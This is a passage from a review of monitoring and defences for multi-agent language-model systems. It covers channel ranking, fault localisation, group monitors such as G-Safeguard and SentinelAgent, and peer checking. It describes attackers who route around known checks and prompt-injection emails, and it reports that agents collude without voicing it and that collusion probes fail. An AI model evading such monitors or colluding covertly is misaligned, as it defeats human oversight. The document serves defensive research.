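The budgets are somewhat larger than their stated percentages because the researchers rounded up to whole channels. In a four-channel chain, for example, a 10% budget covers one channel, or 25%. Across the five topologies in this test, a 10% budget averaged about 16% of the channels, which is why random selection covered more than 10% of attacks. The full ranking still covered twice as many attacks as random selection with the same number of channels.

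Topology alone was hardly better than chance. When the researchers fitted weights to attack data instead of using a plain average, the two features from test runs also did slightly better alone (0.641 on a measure that combines all budgets) than with the six topology features added (0.630). An operator who can do only one kind of analysis should therefore test what happens when messages are missing rather than analyze the network's topology.

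These tests take many runs. With 20 tasks and two tests per channel, the 18 channels of the nine-agent network would need 720 runs, and a complete mesh of 100 agents would need 396,000. The tests also measure the effect of missing information, which differs somewhat from the effect of false information, because an agent that can manage without a message may still believe a false one. Even so, the scores predicted attack success well when the researchers rebuilt the customer service system in LangGraph, a widely used framework for agents, with rank correlations of 0.71 for one model and 0.86 for another.

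The ranking was much less useful for other tasks and networks. In programming, where every agent saw the full specification, it covered only 1.2 percentage points more attacks than random selection at both budgets. On the two random networks, which had many alternative routes, its average correlation with attack success was 0.19, and most of the individual correlations were indistinguishable from zero. So the evidence for checking particular channels comes from systems that divide essential information among agents, and from a test with 20 invented customer cases.

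### From a ranking to working checks

Ranking channels helps little if the check on a channel misses the attack, so the researchers added a detector that compares each message with the receiver's evidence from other sources. If the two conflict, the detector replaces the message with a neutral placeholder and the agents redo the rest of the work.

| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without attacks | Detector calls |
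|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, by rank | 32.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| 20%, random | 14.0% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| 40%, by rank | 33.1% | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| 40%, random | 21.6% | 94.7% | 5,944 |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Monitoring the top fifth of channels prevented nearly as many attacks as monitoring all of them, with less than a quarter of the detector calls. The estimates are imprecise because they come from only ten combinations of model and topology. The 95% confidence intervals are 21% to 44% for the top fifth and 0% to 29% for a random fifth.

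Even with a check on every channel, two thirds of the attacks got through, perhaps partly because of the choice of detector. This detector needs other sources to recognise a false message, but a channel is consequential when the receiver has no other source for the same information. A check against the original records might work better on these channels.

Checks on consequential channels also do more damage when they block harmless messages. The detector stopped about 14% of harmless messages whether the researchers chose channels by rank or at random, but accuracy fell further when they chose by rank. Presumably the blocked messages contained information that the receiver couldn't get elsewhere. Whether the extra protection is worth this loss depends on how common attacks are.

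### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who can work out the ranking will aim for the same channels as the defender. In *MESA*'s tests, a defender who always protected the top two channels did well against an attacker who knew the ranking but not which channels had checks. An attacker who also knew where the checks were attacked the next channels in the ranking instead, and the checks then gave almost no protection in the sparse topologies. The mesh and one other dense topology held up better, because no small set of channels mattered much.

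The usual remedy is to make the choice of which channel to check unpredictable. Suppose a successful attack does 10 units of damage on one channel and 8 on another, and the operator can check only one channel at a time, but the check always stops an attack. If the operator always checks the first channel, the attacker uses the second and does 8 units of damage. If the operator instead checks the first channel with probability 5/9 and the second with probability 4/9, the expected damage is about 4.4 units whichever channel the attacker chooses (10 × 4/9 = 8 × 5/9).

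The researchers tried this by drawing two channels at random from the top four before each run. Against the fully informed attacker, the attack success rate fell from 58% with fixed checks to 48%. Against the attacker who knew only the ranking, it rose from 9% to 13%. Drawing from all channels worked less well against both attackers, so the ranking remains useful even when the defender randomises. These figures come from only three topologies and two models, and a success rate of 48% is still high.

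Most attackers can't reach every channel. Corrupting messages between internal agents did the most damage, succeeding about 70% of the time in the ring, but it requires access to the system itself. Attacks through channels that customers can influence, such as their own messages or records they can edit, succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. The records misled agents more easily than the customer's messages did, because agents treated database reports as facts. When the researchers limited both sides to channels within the attacker's reach, the ranking reduced the attack success rate from 16.3% to 10.4% in the star but made little or no difference in the chain, ring and mesh. An operator who worries mainly about outsiders should expect gains of this size rather than the doubling in the main experiment.

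### Finding where a fault began

Wrong messages can also arise without an attack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, look for the outputs that best help an operator find which step caused a failure. They borrow their method from manufacturing, where a small defect at one station can grow or shrink as the part moves down the line.

The method divides a run into stages, such as retrieving information, reasoning and writing the answer. Each stage has a hidden state, a list of numbers that describes its condition. Two equations connect the stages:

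sₖ = Fₖsₖ₋₁ + Bₖuₖ + Dₖdₖ + wₖ

mₖ = Cₖsₖ + vₖ

Here sₖ is the state at stage k, uₖ the information the stage receives, dₖ a fault that arises there, and mₖ what the operator can measure from the stage's output. The matrix F determines how much of the previous stage's state carries over. B and D describe the effects of inputs and faults, C determines which parts of the state are visible, and w and v are random noise. A stage that verifies what it receives has a small F, because it removes earlier errors.

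Zhang and colleagues fit the equations to runs without faults. When a run fails, they compare each stage's output with what the equations predict and look for the fault that best explains all the deviations. If a browsing agent returns the wrong pair of capital cities, for example, the deviation should appear at the retrieval stage and continue through the later ones. An error in the reasoning stage can't explain that pattern, because reasoning happens after retrieval.

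The same equations show which outputs are worth recording. Suppose there are three stages, the state is a single number, and F is 0.9 throughout. A fault of size 1 at stage 1 has an effect of 0.9 at stage 2 and 0.81 at stage 3. A fault of size 0.9 at stage 2 has the same effects at those two stages. Recording only stages 2 and 3 therefore doesn't distinguish the faults, but also recording stage 1 does.

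To turn this into a rule, Zhang and colleagues choose the set S of at most b stages that maximises

log det(Σ Iₗ + ηI),

where the sum runs over the stages l in S. Iₗ is a matrix that describes how much stage l reveals about each possible fault relative to normal variation, and the tiny number η keeps the logarithm finite. The determinant is close to zero if some combination of faults leaves no trace in the recorded outputs, and large if every fault leaves a distinct one. In the three-stage example, with noise of equal size everywhere and η left out, the determinant is 1 for stages 1 and 2, 0.81 for stages 1 and 3, and 0 for stages 2 and 3. This criterion also has diminishing returns, so greedy selection suits it.

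In 54 failed runs of Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, write code and run it, the method identified the step responsible 39.3% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 31.5% of the time with the best of three ways of asking it, and random guessing 13.6%. On 103 failures from BFCL, a test of how models use tools, the method found the step in 37.5% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 16.5%. The method analyses a run in a fraction of a second without a language model, but it still picks the wrong step in most cases.

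On Magentic-One, recording 10% of the stages gave the same accuracy as recording all of them, but on BFCL, accuracy improved as the researchers recorded more stages. BFCL involves a single agent that calls tools over several turns, so only the Magentic-One result concerns a network. That result comes from 54 failures, so each one accounts for almost two percentage points of accuracy. Many of those runs were probably so short that 10% of their stages was just one or two.

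More information can make the diagnosis worse. Zhang and colleagues hid one agent's outputs at a time from the diagnostic method, but the other agents could still see them. In Magentic-One, hiding the browsing agent's outputs reduced accuracy the most. But on AEGIS, a set of five-agent runs with faults inserted by researchers, hiding the outputs of either of two agents improved the diagnosis. Those outputs apparently varied in ways that obscured the signs of a fault.

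An operator who checks only the most influential channels may miss the places where errors usually enter. Zhang and colleagues used the fitted equations to estimate how much the final result of a Magentic-One run would change if a stage had received no input. Influence varied more than tenfold between stages, and many of the stages that caused failures had little influence. Influence also faded with distance, and an input four stages before a failure had about a third of the effect of the one immediately before it.

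Propagation matters more in some systems than in others. Removing the F term, which carries errors from one stage to the next, lowered accuracy from 37.5% to 27.6% on BFCL, but only from 39.3% to 35.9% on Magentic-One and hardly at all on AEGIS.

The method diagnoses faults and was not tested against adversaries. An attacker could write false messages that resemble normal ones, or interfere at stages that the operator doesn't record. Because the method analyses completed runs, it is better suited to deciding which outputs to log than where to block messages.

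### Hubs and channels compared

*MESA* ranks a channel as less of a concern when its endpoints are well connected. Yet Passaro and colleagues found that overturning a convention takes the fewest agents when they are placed at hubs, with a median critical fraction of 2.6%, compared with 16% for random positions. The studies differ in their tasks, network sizes and the threat they consider.

The task explains some of the contrast. A refund decision has a right answer, and an agent with many sources can use them to reject a false claim. In the naming game neither word is correct, and the only evidence about which to use is what other agents say. A committed hub changes that evidence by repeating its word to many neighbours. But dense links can be protective in both tasks. The mesh was the most robust topology in customer service, and Passaro and colleagues found that, for most models, the complete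 mesh was also harder to tip than sparser networks.

Network size is harder to judge, because nobody has run both tests on networks of similar size. Passaro and colleagues measured critical fractions with 10,000 agents. *Indirect tipping* (2026) studied committed agents in populations of various sizes and found that, as the population grows, the outcome becomes more predictable and the critical fraction approaches a fixed value. In a group of five, a single committed agent is 20% of the population, so a difference between 2.6% and 16% has no meaning there.

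Small networks are just as poor a test of whether a hub's links lower the risk. In a plain star with messages in both directions, the topology features give every channel the same score, because the hub's many links count equally in a message's favour whether the hub sends or receives it. The seven-agent random network with hubs was more varied, but the ranking hardly predicted attacks there. The method therefore assumes that well-connected endpoints lower the risk, and the experiments did not test this separately.

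Most of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about the threat. An attack in customer service altered one channel, while a committed agent controls everything it sends. If someone alters a message from H to W1, the other four workers still have the true version and might expose the false one. If H itself is compromised, it can tell all five workers the same lie, and comparing their messages would only seem to confirm it. The researchers tested attacks on up to five channels at once, but they chose the channels by rank or at random and never attacked all of one agent's channels.

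Hubs aren't especially dangerous per link, even in the naming game, where they reached the necessary share of link ends with fewer agents. The scores for the nine-agent network fit this pattern. Each of H's links scores lower than the link between W5 and X, but H has five links, and their scores add up to 2.96, compared with 1.39 for X and 1.31 for W5. These sums are only a rough guide because ranks don't measure amounts of risk.

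The company in the example should therefore place its checks according to the threat it fears. If it mainly distrusts the supplier's data, it can check the link between W5 and X, which carries every message from the supplier. If it fears that someone could take over the orchestrator, it needs a monitor on all five of H's links, because a check between W5 and X would miss every false instruction from H to its workers.

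## The view that whole groups and traffic patterns should be watched

Some failures don't show in any single message, so checking messages one at a time would miss them. In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents discussed whether spiders approach people. At first they split four to three, and none was more than 63% sure. Some suggested that spiders look for shelter and end up near people by accident. The agents repeated this plausible explanation to one another, and by the third round the group had settled on the wrong answer. One agent that had first chosen the right answer was now 80% sure of the wrong one.

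On this view, monitors should watch groups of agents and the traffic among them, because a group can drift, repeat an error or collude while each message looks harmless. In an experiment supporting this view, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, attacked one of six agents through a tool. They represented each agent's condition as a list of numbers and compared the run with a normal one. No agent's numbers changed by more than 3%, but those for the whole system changed by 52%.

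Some of that gap may come from arithmetic alone. If two agents have the values 10 and −9, their sum is 1. Changing each value by 3%, to 10.3 and −8.73, raises the sum to 1.57, a change of 57%, although neither agent influenced the other. The measurement therefore doesn't prove that the attack grew as it spread, but a monitor that tracks the sum could still detect a change that separate monitors on each agent would miss.

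### Finding the groups

To watch groups, an operator first has to decide which agents belong together. Modularity measures how well a proposed division fits the links. It compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share one would expect if links were random and every agent kept its degree:

Q = Σ [L/m − (D/2m)²].

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of links inside a group, D the sum of its members' degrees, and m the number of links in the whole network. The nine-agent network has m = 9, and two divisions of it make sense:

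| Division | Share of links inside groups | Expected share | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and W1 to W5; X, Y and Z | 0.889 | 0.525 | 0.364 |
| H and W1 to W4; W5, X, Y and Z | 0.889 | 0.500 | 0.389 |

Each division cuts one link, but the second scores higher because its halves are equal, which lowers the expected share. Modularity therefore puts W5 with the supplier, even though W5 works for the company. Grouping the agents by owner is better here, because an operator who relied on modularity would treat messages between W5 and X as traffic within a group and might overlook unusual activity on the only link between the two firms.

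The k-core is the largest set of agents in which each has at least k links to others in the set. To find the 2-core, one repeatedly removes every agent with fewer than two remaining links. Removing W1 to W4 leaves H with only its link to W5, so H is removed next, followed by W5, whose only remaining link is to X. X, Y and Z still have two links each, so they form the 2-core and there is no 3-core.

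H has the most links in the network but isn't in the 2-core, because its workers have no links to one another. The k-core shows where a claim can travel in a circle. If X tells Y something and Y tells Z, Z can repeat it to X, and X may mistake the repetition for confirmation. A claim that H sends to W1 can only return to H from W1.

### What to measure

A group monitor could count messages within each group and between groups, and compare the counts with normal operation. Shi and colleagues set the alarm threshold for their own measure at

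median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the values follow a bell curve. Suppose W5 and X normally exchange 40 messages an hour, with a typical deviation of 4. The alarm then goes off above about 58. Medians are useful here because a few extreme hours in the records hardly change them.

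The monitor could also report new links, such as a first message from X to W3. Sudden agreement is harder to judge. Suppose W1, W2 and W3 answer the same question independently, each is right 80% of the time, and each of four wrong answers is equally likely. All three then give the same wrong answer in 4 × 0.05³ of cases, or once in 2,000 questions. If this happens once in 50 questions, they are probably copying one another, using the same bad source, or sharing a weakness of the same underlying model. An odd phrase or a misspelt product name in all three answers helps to tell these apart because it suggests a common source, though agents that reword what they read will remove this evidence.

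Cloud providers already recommend some of this. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* tells customers to record message rates between agents, how often each workflow runs, response times, error rates for each pair of agents, and changes in topology. It advises collecting these figures during normal operation before switching on alarms, since alarms without a baseline either go off too often or miss problems. The guidance is evidence of what a large provider considers good practice, but it reports no tests of how well the monitoring works, and it recommends AWS's own products.

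### G-Safeguard

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built an early system of this kind in February 2025. After each round of conversation, it goes through three steps:

1. A language model for comparing texts converts what each agent has said, and what has passed over each link, into lists of numbers. Together these form a graph of agents and utterances.
2. A graph neural network updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that sent it messages. After several updates, an agent's numbers also reflect agents further away. The network then estimates the probability that each agent is under an attacker's control.
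3. The system cuts the outgoing links of the agents it has flagged, so they can't influence the next round.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on labelled conversations in which some agents tried to mislead the others. In their tests, attackers manipulated an agent's instructions, memory or tools. The table shows the percentage of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers to common-sense questions when the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, which showed some of the largest effects:

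| Topology | At the start | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 24% | 55% | 31% |
| Tree | 25% | 63% | 29% |
| Star | 25% | 74% | 29% |
| Random | 24% | 76% | 32% |

The defence stopped most of the spread, though it couldn't undo the errors present at the start. It also worked in larger networks without further training. After training on groups of eight, it reduced the share of bad answers among 65 agents from 51% to 12%. But when agents based on Claude 3.5 Haiku were attacked through tools, the share of bad answers was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with the defence than without it in all four topologies.

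Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system acts only after some agents have been compromised. Cutting links can also disrupt legitimate work. If the system flags W5 in the nine-agent network, the company loses contact with its supplier. If it wrongly flags H, all five workers stop receiving instructions.

In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested G-Safeguard on attacks that imitate the format and style of ordinary messages. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged agents that were compromised with the share of compromised agents that were flagged. G-Safeguard scored 0.69 to 0.74 when agents worked in rounds, but only 0.41 to 0.46 when each agent started as soon as its task was ready. In the second case, it also flagged 45% to 50% of the harmless agents. This is a serious weakness because many real networks don't work in rounds.

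Xu and colleagues also found that, in a task that five specialised agents solved together, isolation by G-Safeguard reduced the share of runs that produced a final answer from 96% to 68%. Their own detector, AcMAS, ignores the topology and compares each agent's internal state with that of normal agents. It scored at least 0.92 in every test. On these figures, a good monitor on each agent works better than a monitor on the group, but the comparison comes from the developers of AcMAS, which requires access to the inside of the model.

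### What later versions improved

Newer systems try to repair the damage instead of isolating agents. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers from infected agents, which were harmless until an attacker convinced them of a false claim. An infected agent keeps spreading the claim after the attacker is gone. INFA-Guard therefore replaces attackers with copies of a harmless agent and has a language model correct the replies of infected ones, so all the links between agents stay in place.

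It also uses the topology. An infected agent must have caught the error from a neighbour, so if the detector labels an agent infected but all its neighbours harmless, the detector has probably made a mistake. In the nine-agent network, W1's only neighbour is H, so if W1 is infected, H must be an attacker or infected too. After three rounds with GPT-4o mini, 6.1% of answers were bad under memory attacks and 2.1% under tool attacks, compared with 18.0% and 13.1% for G-Safeguard. The two systems did equally well on mathematics questions.

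Shi and colleagues' SAIGuard acts earlier, before an agent receives a message. A graph neural network simulates how the message would affect that agent and the rest of the network. If the result differs too much from normal operation, the system blocks the message or has the sender rewrite it. SAIGuard reduced the average success rate across four kinds of attack to 5.4%, compared with 17.4% for G-Safeguard and 34.6% without a defence. Accuracy was 89.8%, compared with 79.5% under G-Safeguard.

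When Shi and colleagues removed the simulation, the F1 score for detecting harmful messages fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%. Most of the harmful messages in this test must therefore have been recognisable without predicting their effect on the group, which weakens the result as evidence for group monitoring.

These tests also tend to make detection easier than it would be in practice. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the defence always labels the three agents with the highest scores as attackers. That works if there are three attackers, but it would flag three harmless agents in an ordinary run with no attackers.

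### SentinelAgent

G-Safeguard scores each agent, but a sequence of steps can be harmful even if each step is acceptable. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, May 2025) describes a monitor that examines agents, links and whole paths. Before the network starts, the monitor reads the configuration and draws a graph of all permitted interactions between agents and tools. A language model lists normal and suspicious behaviour for each role, and security experts correct the list and add known attack paths.

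While the agents work, the monitor adds each message and tool call to the graph. It checks whether agents and tools stay within their roles, and whether messages contain hidden instructions. It then compares the path so far with the library of attack paths. If a path matches, the monitor rechecks the agents and links on that path with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing wrong, it refers the case to a person.

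One case study involved an email assistant with three agents, which classified, summarised and answered messages. An attacker's email could make the answering agent send false information in the user's name. The monitor detected the attack from the content of the reply and an unauthorised recipient, since the route alone did not distinguish it from harmless emails. In the other case study, an attacker hid malicious code in a request for a summary. Magentic-One's orchestrator passed it to the agent that runs code, and the monitor traced the chain back to the original request.

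SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both cases, but its developers had constructed them and knew what to look for. Two case studies can't establish a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. They do show that a path can help explain an attack that a content check could detect, as in the email case, and that some attacks, like the one on Magentic-One, can be understood only as a sequence.

### Do more links correct errors or spread them?

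Dense groups of agents need the closest attention if they mostly spread errors, but an operator can leave them alone if they mostly correct their own. Whether they spread or correct errors depends largely on where the agents get their information.

Suppose agents X, Y and Z each consult a different record to answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 65% of the time. A majority vote is right in 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35, or about 72%, of cases. If Y and Z copy X instead, the vote is right only 65% of the time, but the group looks more reliable because its members agree on every question.

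Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, combine this calculation with a model of how errors spread. With independent evidence that is right 65% of the time, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours for its majority vote to reach 90% accuracy. But every neighbour is also someone to mislead. Let k be the number of neighbours, τ the average exposure that a mistaken agent causes over each link before it corrects itself, and q the chance that an exposed agent adopts the error. Each mistaken agent then misleads on average

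qτk

others, and the error multiplies if this exceeds 1. A good network needs enough links for accuracy but fewer than 1/(qτ). For 32 agents with equal numbers of links and τ = 0.12, the possible range is:

| Chance of adopting an error (q) | Numbers of neighbours that meet both conditions |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | None |

The range of workable numbers of links narrows as agents become more credulous, and at q = 2/3 no number is both high enough and low enough. These parameters are only illustrative. The result also changes if each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours. Each additional link then weakens the others, and density no longer affects whether an error starts to multiply.

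Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of grok-4.3 by planting a false claim with one agent and counting how many of its neighbours adopted it. On average, one third did, whether the agent had two neighbours (0.67 adopted it), four (1.33) or five (1.67). In the 12 of 36 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, the claim reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours and 33% when each had four or five.

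Wang and colleagues credit NetSafe, a 2024 study of misinformation among agents, with taking the first step in relating topology to the spread of errors. In their own tests without a defence, the share of bad answers ranged from 55% in the chain to 76% in the random network, which seems to be further evidence that topology matters. A plain star reached 74% with no more links than a chain, so hubs may explain part of the difference.

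In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a wrong or right answer from one agent would change the answer of a group. Six GPT-3.5 agents answered general-knowledge questions. For 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, the researchers made one agent give a wrong answer. For another 500 that the group had got wrong, they gave one agent the right answer. They repeated both tests while removing links between agents, starting with every agent linked to every other and ending with a chain.

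Wrong and right answers both had more influence in the densely linked mesh than in the chain. A wrong answer's influence was up to 19% lower in the chain, and a right answer's was 10.5% higher in the mesh. Accuracy was highest at intermediate densities.

Shen and colleagues' measure of influence understates the effect of density because it divides each agent's influence by the square root of its number of links. Each agent has five links in the mesh and one or two in the chain. If the percentages are relative changes and all agents are equally influential, one agent, whether right or wrong, would change the group's answer about twice as often in the mesh as in the chain.

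In *MESA*'s customer service test, by contrast, the mesh resisted attacks better than the chain because agents held different information and extra links could expose a lie told on one channel. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a faulty agent told all its neighbours the same thing, and no agent had private records to refute it. Both results fit the distinction between independent evidence and copied opinion.

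Newer tests show that agents gain little from copying each other's opinions. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten agents based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B debated difficult questions. When each agent read nine others instead of two, agreement rose from 82% to 90%, but accuracy never exceeded that of agents that reviewed their own answers alone. With only two peers, agents settled on different wrong answers, and the final vote discarded correct answers even more often than with nine.

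Even agents with independent evidence may not correct a peer's error. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studied agents that had enough evidence to answer correctly but received a wrong answer from a peer. Some cited the right evidence in their reasoning but still adopted the peer's conclusion. An operator could reduce this risk by having each agent record its answer and sources before it reads those of other agents. A monitor could then check whether agents changed their minds because of new evidence or only because of other agents' answers.

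Formulas for how opinions spread should also be used with caution. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that a classical model, in which agents average the opinions around them, predicted single steps reasonably well but got the group's final position wrong.

### Detecting collusion

Collusion is the strongest reason to look beyond single agents. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites work in which attackers split a task among several copies of a model. Monitors that checked one copy at a time missed the attack unless the defender knew which copies were part of it.

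Agents may also leave little trace of collusion in what they write. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) examined a setting where agents judged one another's work and nobody told them to collude. By the researchers' definition, at least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds, but an agent put reasoning about colluding into words in only two of those. Some of the other cases may have been poor judgement rather than collusion.

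Several research groups have therefore tried to detect collusion from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. They report results as an AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random colluder a higher score than a random honest agent. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection 1. Early detectors came close to 1, but Mohsin and Rahman suspected that they had only learned to recognise the instruction to collude. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused:

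| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Published detector, colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
| New detector trained with refusers, instruction present | 1.00 |
| The same detector, instruction removed | 0.61 |
| Detector trained on agents' free choices, instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into the model, no instruction | 0.995 |

The published detector did no better than chance. Mohsin and Rahman's version of AcMAS, the method that had outperformed G-Safeguard, flagged 88% of the colluders but also 85% of the refusers. High scores in earlier tests are therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises a decision to collude. The last two rows suggest that activations contain some information about goals or decisions, but the detector trained on free choices caught only 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

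Reading the whole group's conversation was not an adequate substitute. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's secret aim before the vote. The best detector that Mohsin and Rahman could build from public positions caught 5% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. After the vote, a simple rule based only on who voted for what reached an AUROC of 0.990, but the group had already made its decision. Patterns in behaviour can thus be more useful for investigating collusion than for preventing it.

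### Tight groups are often good teams

Dense groups are usually doing nothing wrong, which is the obvious objection to monitoring them. X, Y and Z exchange many messages because they work for the same supplier. Close links may also sustain cooperation, as in the clusters on Nowak and May's grid. A team that has worked together for a while is likely to agree often and use the same phrases, and may send more messages before a deadline.

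As with checks on single actions, most alarms would be false if collusion is rare. Suppose five of 1,000 groups are colluding, and a monitor catches 45% of colluding groups but also flags 1% of honest ones. It would flag about two colluding groups and ten honest ones. An operator who cut the links of every flagged group would disrupt far more ordinary work than collusion.

Comparing each group with its own past avoids some of these mistakes. X, Y and Z would then raise an alarm only if their behaviour changed, not because they were close. Such changes might include a sudden increase in messages or agreement on questions where they used to differ. But a legitimate new task also changes a group's behaviour, and if a group colluded from the start, its baseline would include the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman found that rewording prompts was enough to invalidate the false-alarm rate they had set,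 so operators need to measure the rate again after such changes.

How an operator responds to an alarm matters as much as the threshold for raising it. The operator could first compare a flagged group's claims with the original records, or have an agent from outside the group repeat one of the tasks. Either check does little harm if the group turns out to be a good team. Irreversible actions, such as payments or the release of private data, could wait until the check is complete.

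## The view that agents should check one another

On this view, agents should check their peers because the agent that receives a message often knows what it should have contained, while a monitor outside the network may not. If the supplier's agent X promised W5 a delivery on Tuesday and now says Thursday, W5 can notice the change at once, but a monitor would need the history of the whole deal. An agent that finds a fault can correct it, penalise the peer responsible, warn others or report it to a person.

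Mutual checking also scales better than central monitoring. If every agent reviews two others, each does two reviews whether the network has nine agents or 9,000, while a central monitor has a thousand times as much work in the larger network. A compromised reviewer affects only the agents it reviews, so nobody has to trust a single monitor with the whole network.

Some networks leave little room to distribute checking, though. In the nine-agent network, W1 to W4 have only one neighbour, the orchestrator H. If agents check only their neighbours, H does nearly all the checking on the company's side. The operator could instead add a link so that W2 can review W1's work, or draw reviewers at random. If X, Y and Z collude and review one another, none of them will object to anything. If the operator draws two reviewers for X at random from the other eight agents, the chance of getting both Y and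 Z is 2/8 × 1/7, or less than 4%.

### When cheating doesn't pay

An agent that weighs costs and benefits has no reason to cheat if

p × L > g,

where g is its gain from cheating, p the chance that a peer detects it, and L the loss it then suffers. In the earlier example, an agent saves 1 by not testing its code. If its partner notices a quarter of the time, the loss must exceed 4.

The loss can be future earnings instead of a fine. If W5 skips its tests, X can stop dealing with it, and W5 then loses the 2 points it would have earned in each later round. This threat is strong enough to deter W5 if it expects more than two further rounds with X. It doesn't deter an agent that the operator will shut down at the end of its task, because that agent has no later rounds to lose.

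False alarms weaken the incentive because they penalise honest agents too. If a is the chance that an honest agent is wrongly penalised, the condition becomes (p − a) × L > g. In the example, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the necessary loss from 4 to 5.

Orchestrators have more to gain from skipping tests. H saves 5 by skipping them for all five workers. If each worker independently has a 25% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices is 76%, so a single penalty has to exceed about 6.6 to outweigh the saving. But if every worker that notices imposes its own penalty, a penalty of 4 from each is again enough.

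All of this assumes that somebody responds to penalties. A language model has no money of its own to lose, and it may not connect a lower score today with a choice it made several tasks ago. Its owner might respond instead, for example by changing the agent's instructions after losing a customer. If neither responds, a peer can still refuse bad work, but the threat of detection won't stop the agent from producing it.

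### Who does the checking?

Reviews take time and tokens, and the benefit often goes to others. Suppose a review of H's plan would save each of the five workers 1 point, but the reviewer would lose 0.5 points by doing it. Every worker wants a review, but each would prefer that another worker did it. This is the second-order problem, in which the checks meant to protect cooperation themselves depend on cooperation.

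Game theorists call this case the volunteer's dilemma. It resembles the snowdrift game, with more than two drivers. If the workers can't agree on a reviewer, suppose that each reviews the plan with probability x. A worker's own review makes a difference only if none of the other four does one, so reviewing and not reviewing are equally good when

(1 − x)⁴ = 0.5.

Each worker then reviews the plan about 16% of the time, and in 42% of cases nobody does. With only two workers, each would review it half the time, and the plan would go unreviewed in 25% of cases. More potential reviewers can therefore mean less review, so peer checking does not always scale with the network. A single operator can solve the problem by assigning reviewers in turn, but agents with different owners need some other reason to check.

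Penalties raise the same difficulty, because imposing one usually lowers the punisher's own payoff. An agent that cooperates but leaves the punishing to others earns more than one that cooperates and punishes. If agents copy whoever earns most, the punishers die out and the defectors can return. Punishing those who fail to punish doesn't solve the problem, because agents can leave that punishing to others as well.

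One answer is to pay reviewers a bounty for each fault they find. Suppose 5% of plans are faulty and a reviewer finds half of the faults, or one in every 40 reviews. If each review costs the reviewer 0.5, the bounty has to exceed 20 to make reviewing worthwhile. If the reviews deter carelessness and only 1% of plans are faulty, the reviewer finds one fault in every 200 reviews and the bounty has to exceed 100. The operator can keep the minimum at 20 by planting known faults in another 4% of plans and paying for those as well.

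A bounty also tempts reviewers to accuse everyone. With a bounty of 20 points and 5% of plans faulty, a reviewer that flagged every plan unread would gain an average of 1 point per plan. A fine of slightly more than 1 point for each rejected accusation removes that profit. But someone then has to judge the accusations, and others must trust that judge in turn.

### Reputation and gossip

Reputation is a cheaper answer, because an agent that withholds help from a known defector saves the cost of helping. Suppose agents keep meeting new partners and know a partner's record with probability q. Cooperators help everyone except known defectors. Among them, a cooperator earns b − c per meeting, while a defector receives b only when its partner doesn't recognise it, which gives b(1 − q) on average. Cooperation is the better choice if

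q > c/b.

Nowak gives this rule in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006). With b = 3 and c = 1, agents need to know their partners' records more than a third of the time. Gossip helps agents reach that level because they can learn about partners they have never met. For example, W5 could tell H that X delivers late, and H could tell a worker that is about to deal with X.

Wrong gossip raises the minimum q. If cooperators mistake one another for defectors in a tenth of meetings, each earns 1.8 instead of 2, and q has to exceed 40%. An accurate record can also mislead if it leaves out the reason for a refusal. If W5 refuses to help Y because Y has cheated, an agent that sees only the refusal may conclude that W5 is the defector. A useful reputation system therefore records the reason for each refusal.

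Agents may not pass on the information that others need most. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents form opinions of one another through direct dealings and gossip, then decide whom to keep as a partner. In both scenarios, reputation prevented cooperation from collapsing, and exploitative agents ended up isolated. But the agents preferred to share good news about their peers. That may help cooperative agents find partners, but gossip must also include warnings if agents are to use it to check one another.

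### What happened when language models judged their peers

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested reputation and punishment together. Twelve agents took turns deciding how much of their resources to give to a partner, who received twice the amount. The donor saw how that partner had treated others. The experiment ran for ten generations. After each one, the richer half survived, and newcomers could learn from the survivors' strategies.

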